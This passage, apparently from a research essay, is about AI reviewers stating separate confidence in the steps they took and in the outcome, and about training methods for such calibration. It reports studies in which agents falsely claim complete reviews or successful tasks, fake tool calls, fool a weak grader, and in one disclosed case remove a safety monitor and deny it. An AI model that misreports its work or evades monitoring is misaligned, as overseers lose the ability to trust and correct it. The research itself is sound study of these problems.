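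Patil and colleagues also doubt that the favourable experiments apply to real organisations. Most participants in the process groups did not know which methods their evaluators would approve, so they had to think carefully enough to satisfy almost anyone. An employee with a written list knows what the evaluator wants and may do only that. The interview may also have made participants feel that the researchers valued their views, while people in the outcome groups often received only a bonus.

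An AI reviewer with a protocol is much like the employee with the list, so these experiments give little reason to expect that grading it on the steps would improve its judgment. It is also unclear whether a language model would respond to stress or respect as a person does. But the worry about ritual doesn't depend on human feelings, because a company that grades its reviewer only on whether it followed the list doesn't reward it for warning about the blood test.

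Grading only on outcomes has a different danger. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen that gave people a rule for making uncertain judgments. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule and tried to find something better. An AI reviewer that behaved this way might notice what the protocol leaves out, but it might also abandon a good protocol.

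A reviewer can hide behind "every step was correct" more easily when its note doesn't have to mention the result. The risk of hiding is therefore a reason to require a statement about the outcome, rather than to drop the one about the steps. But the reviewer could hide just as easily behind "outcome not assessed" if it writes that on every file. It should also be required to report any specific problem it has noticed, just as an accountant must refuse to carry out checks they know to be wrong for the purpose.

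### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The companies that build language models publish general rules on honesty, which apply to an AI reviewer built on one of those models. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It released a new version on 29 October 2026 and explained it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the new version's five core values is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model should make errors and risks visible.

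A reviewer that noticed the missing blood test but wrote only "approved, 99%" would fall short of that standard, because it would leave out a known risk. But the standard as described does not distinguish confidence in the steps from confidence in the result. "Uncertain about" could refer to either, and the reviewer could meet the standard by adding a sentence about the blood test, without giving a second figure.

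Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. In its announcement, *Claude new constitution*, the company says it wants Claude to hold "high standards of honesty". *Claude’s Constitution*, a set of third-party notes on the document, lists "truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive" among its themes.

Calibration alone doesn't determine what a reviewer should state, because the bank's "98%" was perfectly calibrated about the steps and could still be misread. The norm against deception is more relevant, because a reviewer that has good reason to expect the misreading, and could prevent it with a few words, is at least close to misleading the doctor. But like OpenAI's value, these themes are too general to require two separate statements.

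A clinic that wants both will probably have to ask for them. OpenAI's rules leave room for this, since most are defaults that developers and users can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The clinic would also have to check that the reviewer does as asked, because OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The week before the update, it disclosed that one of its agents had been dishonest about its work, removing a safety monitor and then denying it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Spec.

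### Four rules for one prescription

A clinic could adopt any of four rules for its AI reviewer. How the reviewer handles the chlorthalidone request depends partly on whether the clinic knows how often patients like this one have a result that should stop the drug.

| Rule | If the clinic knows the 4% rate | If nobody knows the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always state both | "Steps 99%, result 96%" | "Steps 99%" and an invented figure for the result |
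| State both only when they diverge | One figure or two, depending on how large a gap counts | "Steps 99%", with nothing to compare it to |
| State procedure only, and say the outcome was not assessed | "Steps 99%, outcome not assessed" | The same |
| Withhold approval when outcome confidence is low | Renew or hold, depending on the threshold | Hold all such requests or none |

Requiring the reviewer to always state both works well when the clinic knows the rate. The doctor sees that the chance of a wrong result is four times the chance of a faulty step and can decide whether to order a test first. Without a rate, the reviewer has to make up a number. The clinic can fix this by accepting "no basis for a figure" as an answer, and "does not apply" for lotteries.

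Stating both figures only when they diverge would keep most notes short, but the reviewer would still have to estimate both for every file. The clinic would also have to define divergence. A threshold of ten percentage points would miss this patient, because 99% and 96% are only three points apart. Worse, readers would come to assume from a single figure that the outcome was fine too. If the reviewer overlooked the missing test, its note would look the same as one for a patient whose potassium was normal last week.

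Stating only the procedure is the rule closest to an accountant's agreed-upon procedures report. It never requires an invented number, and it suits a reviewer that has no information about outcomes. In this case, though, the reviewer knows there has been no blood test for two years. "Outcome not assessed" would appear both on this request and on one with a perfect set of recent tests, so the doctor could not use it to tell them apart. The rule becomes much better if the reviewer must also report the missing test.

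Withholding approval differs from the other rules because it governs what the reviewer does, and a clinic could combine it with any of them. It needs a threshold. Let H be the harm of a wrong renewal, D the harm of needlessly delaying a right one, and q the outcome confidence. Renewing has an expected harm of (1 − q)H and holding has one of qD, so renewing is better when

q > H / (H + D)

If a wrong renewal is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 95.2% and the reviewer should renew at 96% confidence. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 98.0% and the reviewer should hold the request. The reviewer's confidence can't determine which ratio is right, because that is a judgment about patients' welfare.

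This rule risks making the reviewer too cautious. Delay can harm a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, and Doctronic's physicians already thought 31% of its AI's escalations were unnecessary. A reviewer that set its own threshold would also overrule the doctors who wrote the protocol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, takes the new Spec to mean that the model should warn people about a bad choice but not substitute its own judgment for theirs. On that reading, the clinic should set the threshold and the reviewer should apply it.

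The first and third rules work best together, with the third replacing the first when there is no evidence for a second figure. For this patient, the note could read: "All protocol items complete, 99%. No blood test for two years. About 4 in 100 similar patients have a result that should stop this drug." If nobody knew the rate, the last sentence would become "Outcome not assessed", and the doctor would still know which test to order. If no doctor reads the note before the pharmacy fills the prescription, its wording can't protect the patient, so the clinic also needs the fourth rule, including a decision on what to do when the rate is unknown.

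## Can a language model tell what its confidence rests on?

An AI reviewer needs an accurate account of its own work to write "All protocol items complete, 99%" about the chlorthalidone patient. It also needs information about the outcomes of similar cases before it can add that about 4 in 100 such patients should stop the drug. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly with arithmetic, software files and exam questions. They never asked a model for both figures, so the results apply to a medical or compliance reviewer only by analogy.

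### Carrying out a long list of steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on written arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. A 5-step procedure might start with the numbers 6 and 2. The model adds them to get 8, subtracts 2 to get 6, divides by 2 to get 3, multiplies by the earlier 8 to get 24, and subtracts the earlier 6 to get 18. Each step is easy, and the model is given the whole procedure. On average, the first answer was right for 63% of the 5-step procedures but only 20% of the 95-step ones. Some failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones.

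Ten of the models usually wrote out their intermediate steps, so the researchers could check each step against the model's own earlier values. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest.

The outputs often looked complete, but only 36.9% of those that showed the right number of steps had every step correct. A numbered list of steps is therefore not much better than a ticked box as evidence that the steps were done correctly. In 12–20% of examples, seven of the ten models reached the right answer despite a wrong step, perhaps because later steps sometimes didn't use the wrong value.

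The largest models in the study were gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. The study included no leading commercial models, and newer models exist. GPT-5.5 had a 72.7% success rate on chains of 20 software tasks, which suggests that stronger models would do much better, so a reviewer's designers shouldn't apply these error rates to their own system.

### Claims of work that nobody did

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that more closely matches file review. The researchers told agents built on 12 models to review every file in a collection, for example before a company released a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line found only in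 that file.

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Even if all 366 complete reviews ended with a claim of completeness, the share of such claims that were true would be only

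366 / (366 + 409) = 47%

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

The agents had the information they needed to report accurately, because the text they were working from included a record of what they had opened. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but didn't test this.

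The collections were deliberately made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't describe agents' work in general. The models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, may behave differently.

Agents sometimes claim success when the task has failed. An airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 ended with a false claim of success, which is 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

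An AI final reviewer that reads another agent's transcript may not notice what its confidence rests on. Advani asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one as more suspect only 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Supplying the full task specification didn't help. A simple program trained on word patterns scored about 83%. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. They were fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

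### Checking what the system did

Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether its action succeeded. If it orders a refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives, it sees the same error message whether or not the refund went through. Wang (2026) points out in *Callability Is Not Operability* that better reasoning cannot reliably distinguish two situations that look identical to the agent. The agent needs a way to look up what happened.

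Wang made a test system give false reports about whether tasks had succeeded, and compared agents that could check the true final state with agents that couldn't. The check reduced wrong claims about the result by 27.8 percentage points on average. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided these errors by reporting more cautiously. Because Wang created the faults on purpose, the figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes in normal use.

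GPT-5.6 Sol was far less careful in the file-review test. It left at least one file unopened in 59 of 100 reviews, and in 56 of those it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. An organisation that finds its reviewer honest about whether a payment went through shouldn't assume it will be equally honest about how much it read.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer's chain of thought might include "I compared the bottle label with the pharmacy record", which looks like evidence that the reviewer did so.

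Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. Researchers included a hint to the answer in a question and checked whether models that used the hint mentioned it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which summarises this work, reports that models frequently relied on the hint without mentioning it. An AI compliance reviewer might approve a file because of a manager's note that the customer is "fine", but mention only the passport and the sanctions search in its explanation.

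Later research gives a more mixed picture. According to the same summary, written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. But *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that nine open models often kept writing after they had internally settled on an answer. These models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Writing out the reasoning can make an answer more accurate without revealing when the model reached it.

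In Qwen3-Max-Thinking's false successes, for example, Advani found that the written reasoning included no check of the system's state. The model inferred that the requested action should have worked and then reported the task complete. Training may contribute to this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that developers reward models for reasoning that leads to successful outcomes, which is different from rewarding an accurate record.

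A faithful account can also be wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and treats validity as a separate question. A reviewer that misread the dose on a label could faithfully report the dose it relied on, but its check would still be faulty.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. Someone should investigate if the reviewer writes that it couldn't open the pharmacy record. But when it writes that it compared the two documents, someone still has to check that it opened both.

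### Two directions inside a model

The reviewer's confidence in the result raises a different problem, because a model may contain a better estimate than the one it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for that estimate in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model answer the same question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that weights each activation, to predict this success rate before the model began its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's verbalized confidence, the figure it would state if asked.

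The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. If a and b are the two sets of weights, the usual measure of how closely the directions agree is their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The two probes' similarity stayed below 0.04, so they were nearly at right angles. Shifting the activations in the direction that raises stated confidence would therefore barely change the accuracy probe's reading.

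Stated confidence and accuracy could still be related, because readings along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together across questions. To look for a weaker connection, Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each quantity. These groups were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones.

A model's internal representations of confidence and accuracy were less aligned when it solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The researchers measured the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. The similarity between these two differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. This is a reason to try asking a reviewer for its confidence in a separate step.

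The researchers then used the probe to correct the stated figure, by a method called steering. They subtracted a model's average activations when it stated low confidence from those when it stated high confidence on the same questions. Adding a multiple of this difference, v, to the activations h changes what the model states:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α raises the stated confidence and a negative α lowers it. If the probe predicts 60% accuracy on a question, the method uses the α that produced an average stated confidence of 60% in earlier tests.

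On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. All three models are small, and whether much newer and larger models have the same two directions is an open question. Steering also needs access to a model's activations, which a clinic that rents a commercial model usually won't have.

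*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated across ten tasks with the probabilities they assigned to their words. It describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel", meaning that some of the internal information doesn't reach the user. Models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence, but they weren't reliably better calibrated.

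These tests mostly used questions with known answers. Forecasts are closer to a reviewer's outcome confidence because the right answer emerges only later. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small model's forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 75% came true 44% of the time. A probe's estimates were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence.

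But a probe can't detect a fact the model has no information about. The chlorthalidone patient's potassium level appears in neither her answers nor the pharmacy record. A probe might pick up signs that such patients are at risk, but training it would require the blood results of many earlier patients, which would also reveal the 4% rate directly.

### Acting on stated confidence

A clinic might hope that a reviewer with low confidence would hold back a renewal on its own. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with exam questions in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer incurred a penalty, and declining to answer scored zero. The clinic's threshold for renewals applies here too, with the penalty representing the harm of a wrong renewal and the one point representing the harm of a needless delay. At a penalty of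 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident.

The ten models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never declined to answer, even at penalties of up to 100 points. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, yet its decisions followed the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers instead applied the rule to each model's stated confidence, every model's score improved. Until someone tests newer models, a clinic should have ordinary software apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence.

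*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence affects what models do. It studies whether a model's confidence in an answer predicts whether it will decline the question when it has that option. The paper's claim could be true even if models do not become more cautious when mistakes have worse consequences, since a model could still decline the questions it finds hardest.

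### How the scale and the evidence change the figure

The difference between 99% and 96% matters to the chlorthalidone patient, but models may not report confidence finely enough to express it. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Three values made up 78–92% of the responses. With a scale from 0 to 20, the models' confidence better predicted whether they were right.

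The confidence values that models state also cluster near the top of the scale. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one response in 20, and mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong.

They also compared answer formats, using a version of Qwen3-8B already trained to improve its calibration. On mathematics, percentages separated right answers from wrong ones better than the words "low", "medium" and "high" did. On unfamiliar tasks, however, percentages looked more precise but matched accuracy less closely. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 32.8 points with percentages and 24.1 with words.

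The wording of the request also affects the confidence figure a model gives, although *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that this effect is smaller in larger models. A clinic that calibrates its reviewer with one question and scale should keep using both, or repeat the calibration if it changes either.

Giving a model evidence can make its confidence more informative. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 labelled possible answers to medical exam questions as true, false or unknown, working either from memory or from a supplied explanation based on a database of medical facts. With the explanation, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the answers it labelled true or false rose from 89.7% to 96.0%, and its confidence distinguished right from wrong labels more clearly.

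"Unknown" labels increased by a small amount when the models had the explanation, from 2.1% to 3.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 0.3% to 3.6% for DeepSeek-R1, though the researchers call the increase substantial. The explanations were accurate and probably pointed toward the right answers. A bank's reviewer can't be sure that what it reads is accurate, and a convincing forged passport could make it more confident in the wrong result.

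### Where each figure should come from

These experiments seem to imply that neither figure should rest mainly on the model's own account, but none of them tested a reviewer built on other records.

For the procedural figure, the software around the model can log which documents the model opened, which questions it asked and how the patient answered. Some steps leave a much better record than others.

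| Step in the renewal | Record that could support it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the label with the pharmacy record | Log of both documents, plus a program's comparison | Whether the program read the photograph correctly |
| Ask about side effects | Transcript of the questions and answers | Whether the reviewer understood the answers |
| Decide whether an answer is a warning sign | Only the decision and the written reasoning | Whether the judgment was sound |

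An agent can also open a document and miss what is wrong with it. In the file-review test, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The clinic can use a log to confirm that an agent received those lines, but the agent would still miss about one defect in six. To measure how reliable the agent is on steps that need judgment, the clinic would have to recheck a sample of them.

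The reviewer must not be able to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a grader to inspect their records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

To calculate the outcome figure, the clinic needs blood results from earlier patients, including some whose renewals looked normal. The model's stated confidence could still help sort new requests by risk, provided the clinic has compared it with those results. If only 90% of the past renewals that the reviewer rated at 96% turned out to be right, the doctor should see 90%.

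## How could a model be trained to keep the two apart?

Suppose a clinic's model writes 96% both for a woman who had a normal blood test last week and for one who has had no test in two years. The clinic can correct the 96% to 90% before the doctor sees it, but any correction gives both patients the same new figure. The doctor still can't tell them apart, so the model has to learn the difference in training.

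Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program or another model gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward can depend on the steps, the final answer or the stated confidence.

### Rewarding steps or answers

Process supervision rewards a model for each correct step, while outcome supervision rewards only a correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on mathematics word problems in 2022. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), outcome supervision needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while process supervision substantially reduced errors in the steps. Lightman and colleagues took process supervision further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), where people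 labelled the individual steps.

Palandye and colleagues trained a model with only half a billion parameters on school mathematics. Their process reward was the share of steps whose numbers matched a reference solution.

| Reward | Right answers (1,319 questions) | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

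The model rewarded only for steps got the most answers right but had the least valid reasoning, with long chains that often contradicted themselves. The validity figures are rough because they come from 45 questions and one tiny model. Still, a bank that rewarded its reviewer for each correct tick would run a similar risk.

Process rewards can also favour wrong reasoning that reads well. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate model to score each step of a solution. One problem asked for the largest possible value of a fraction involving four positive numbers. The right answer is about 0.81, but one attempt wrongly assumed the four numbers had to be equal and got 0.75. Its algebra was otherwise tidy, and its process score was 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong attempts at that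 problem.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues therefore subtract that average from the process score of every wrong attempt, which leaves this one with a bonus of only 0.093. Wrong attempts then gain nothing on average from good style, though the better ones still rank above the worse ones. A small model trained this way solved 74.9% of a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 67.8% without the subtraction and 68.4% for a model trained on answers alone. The correction requires knowing which answers are wrong, and the bank usually doesn't know that.

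Outcome supervision has a different weakness, which is that it can reward a right choice made for a poor reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied AI judges that choose the better of two replies and list their reasons. In one case, a user had asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right reply partly because it accepted that reply's heading, "Under 100 Characters", much as a reviewer might accept a ticked box. The stronger o3 chose the same reply after checking the lengths, and also noted that the other reply never named the product.

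Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a judge model only for correct verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of human experts' reasons that it gave fell from 25% to 21%, while the share of its own reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the experts' reasons, the model gave 37% of the experts' reasons, and praise without comparison almost disappeared. Rewarding only the reasons led the model to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

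Multiplying the reward for the steps by the reward for the result suits a judge that should get both right, but not a reviewer that has to report on them separately. The product would be zero if either was wrong, so the model couldn't learn from it which part had failed.

### A separate reward for confidence

Training on right answers also tends to make models overconfident. In Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a model's average confidence rose from about 88% to over 98% during such training, although many of its answers were still wrong. An obvious remedy is to add a penalty for poor calibration to the same reward. The researchers argue that this sets up a conflict. They measure how far the change that most improves accuracy agrees with the change that most improves calibration:

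agreement = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

ℓ is the calibration penalty, c is the model's average confidence, R is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence attached to each attempt. If the model is overconfident, raising c raises the penalty, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. Right attempts usually have higher confidence than wrong ones, so the covariance of R and φ is positive too. The agreement is then negative, so a small step towards better accuracy makes calibration worse.

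This calculation treats accuracy as fixed inside the penalty. But a model that becomes more accurate also closes part of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so the conflict is probably weaker than the formula implies. The experiments are better evidence than the calculation for keeping the rewards separate.

The researchers' method, DCPO, splits the output into two blocks. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and this reward affects only the tokens (word fragments) in the reasoning block. The confidence block has its own reward:

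−|stated confidence − target|

The target combines the correctness of each attempt with the success rate of all attempts at the problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets six right, and the two parts count equally. The target is then 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one. Including the success rate makes the target less noisy, and including the attempt's own correctness teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

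Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on Qwen3-8B with five sets of mathematics problems. The gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Right answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.4% | 43.5 |
| Right answers only | 57.4% | 37.2 |
| Brier penalty in a shared reward (RLCR) | 56.5% | 13.9 |
| DCPO without separate credit | 57.3% | 25.8 |
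| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8 |

RLCR, an earlier method by Damani and colleagues, closed nearly as much of the gap as DCPO, so separate credit improved on RLCR mainly in accuracy. DCPO did not make the model better at mathematics than ordinary training on right answers, which reached 60.4% when the model didn't have to state its confidence.

### Two confidences, each with its own target

DCPO trains only one figure. VL-Calibration trains two, for models that answer questions about images. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, have the model describe the image and state its confidence in the description, then reason about the question, state its confidence in the reasoning and answer. A harmonic mean combines the two figures into an overall confidence. With 90% for the image and 30% for the reasoning, this gives

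(2 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 45%

The harmonic mean gives more weight to the weaker part than the ordinary average, which would be 60%. It differs from the probability that both parts are right, which is 27% if 30% is the chance of sound reasoning given a correct description.

The ideal reward would be 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of the overall confidence and the squared error of the visual confidence. But nobody had labelled whether each description was correct, so the researchers built a substitute score from two measurements. They hid 80% of the image and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed, since a description that barely depends on the image is probably guesswork. They also measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. A description scores well if it depends heavily on the image and the model concentrated its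 probability on a few words at each step. The score ranks a correct description above an incorrect one about 75% of the time, with correctness judged by Gemini 3 Pro.

Across 13 sets of questions, the calibration gap of a four-billion-parameter model fell from 42.1 to 9.8 points, while the best competing method left a gap of 16.7. Accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 70.4% for that method.

Asking for two figures was not enough by itself. When the researchers split the confidence in two but trained only the combined figure, the gap was 16.4 points, almost the same as with a single confidence. A bank should expect a similar result if it adds a second box to its reviewer's form without adding a second source of labels.

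Xiao and colleagues also removed the images and left the questions unchanged. Average confidence fell from 83% to 22%, while a model trained by RLCR was still 53% confident without the image. But the reasoning confidence has no label of its own, and training adjusts it only through the harmonic mean. Because 90% and 30% produce the same overall figure as 45% and 45%, a well-calibrated combination doesn't guarantee that either part measures what it appears to measure.

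In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a model states its confidence before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. The label for the first figure is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, since the model has only the question to go on. By the second, it can also see its own answer, so the label is whether that answer is right. Both rewards use squared error.

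On mathematics, a seven-billion-parameter model had a calibration gap of 2.8 points after answering, compared with 5.9 for the best single-confidence method. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about a point lower than with training on right answers alone. The researchers chose the best version of each method using the same questions they report results on, so the figures probably overstate every method's performance slightly. On a set of obscure factual questions, which the model answered correctly only 5% of the time, the gap was still 29.6 points.

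Finlay and colleagues swapped the labels to test whether the match between figure and label matters. On the mathematics questions, the smaller model did slightly better with the swapped labels (2.4 points), but a model with 30 billion parameters did much worse (8.7 points instead of 2.2). Swapping the labels widened both models' gaps on all three sets of unfamiliar questions. This supports training a reviewer's procedural confidence on labels about steps and its outcome confidence on labels about results, though both of CALIBER's figures concern the same answer.

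CALIBER also had a problem that a reviewer would probably share. The label for the opening confidence is the question's success rate, which is the same for every attempt. If the model writes nearly the same opening confidence each time, the rewards barely differ and the model learns little from them. The opening confidences collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered, so the researchers had to train the opening confidence by itself first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 training steps.

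### Confidence along the way

A reviewer's confidence should also change as it reads a file, for instance when it finds a mismatched address. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains for this with a method called RLCM. The method interrupts the model at several points in its reasoning and makes it answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A probe learns to predict this share from the model's activations.

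The model then receives a bonus equal to the probe's average confidence at the promising points minus its average confidence at the unpromising ones. On five sets of math problems, this model's calibration gap was 9.1 points, compared with 13.0 for a model trained on right answers alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 61.8% and 62.1% respectively.

Wang and colleagues compared this margin with a Brier penalty, which counts against using Brier penalties for a reviewer.

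| Confidence reward | Gap on Olympiad problems | Gap on AIME 2024 | Gap on AIME 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brier penalty, final answer only | 20.0 | 22.4 | 31.7 |
| Brier penalty along the way | 10.0 | 6.4 | 17.1 |
| Margin along the way (RLCM) | 6.8 | 6.1 | 12.3 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding confidence along the way, and the margin added a smaller amount. The margin also can't teach a model to match 96% confidence to a 96% success rate, because it rewards only the gap between confidence at good points and at bad ones. Confidence of 90% and 50% earns the same bonus as 50% and 10%. RLCM still gets usable probabilities because it trains the probe separately to match the success rates. If a doctor will read the reviewer's actual number, the reviewer's training needs a similar signal.

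### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method closer to procedural confidence. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a separate report, called a confession. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed them, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgments. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a breach doesn't reduce the model's reward.

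In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. That figure depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in half of the tests, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its breaches.

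OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader. The model learned to give answers that fooled the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all its breaches. Admitting the trick was apparently the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. Willison (2026) quotes a follow-up post in which OpenAI's researchers compare confessions to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and keep the reward from its bad behaviour.

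The experiments were small, and the method doesn't stop a model from breaking the rules. Most missed confessions happened because the model misunderstood an instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. An AI reviewer could learn to admit that it never opened the pharmacy record, but it couldn't confess to using last year's form if it didn't know there was a new one. A confession also doesn't include a probability or cover whether the result is right.

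*Double-Calibration* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in the evidence from confidence in the answer. Lu and colleagues trained a small model to find evidence in a database of facts and rate how reliable it is. For a question about Snoopy's brother, "sibling of Snoopy" leads to both Spike and Belle, so it gets 50%. Adding "male" leaves only Spike, but gets 75% rather than 100% because the formula is conservative when there are few examples. The rating is similar to the rate of a validated procedure, since it estimates how often a kind of evidence leads to a right answer. A larger model then reads the evidence and its rating, and states its confidence in the answer. But Lu and colleagues used training only for the evidence rating, and obtained the confidence in the answer by prompting.

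None of these methods trains a model to state both the probability that every required step was correct and the probability that the result is right.

### A proposed reward for a reviewer

The parts for such a method exist, and a developer could combine them as follows. This is a proposal that still needs an experiment. The reviewer writes its reasoning and recommendation, then its procedural confidence a, then its outcome confidence b. Let S be 1 if every required step was correct and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 if the result was right and 0 otherwise, and let T be a reward for the review itself. The total is

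T − (a − S)² − (b − Y)²

This resembles the ideal reward in VL-Calibration, except that each confidence has its own label and no formula combines them. As in DCPO, each part of the reward should affect only its own part of the output. T trains the reasoning and recommendation, the penalty on a trains the tokens that state a, and the penalty on b trains those that state b.

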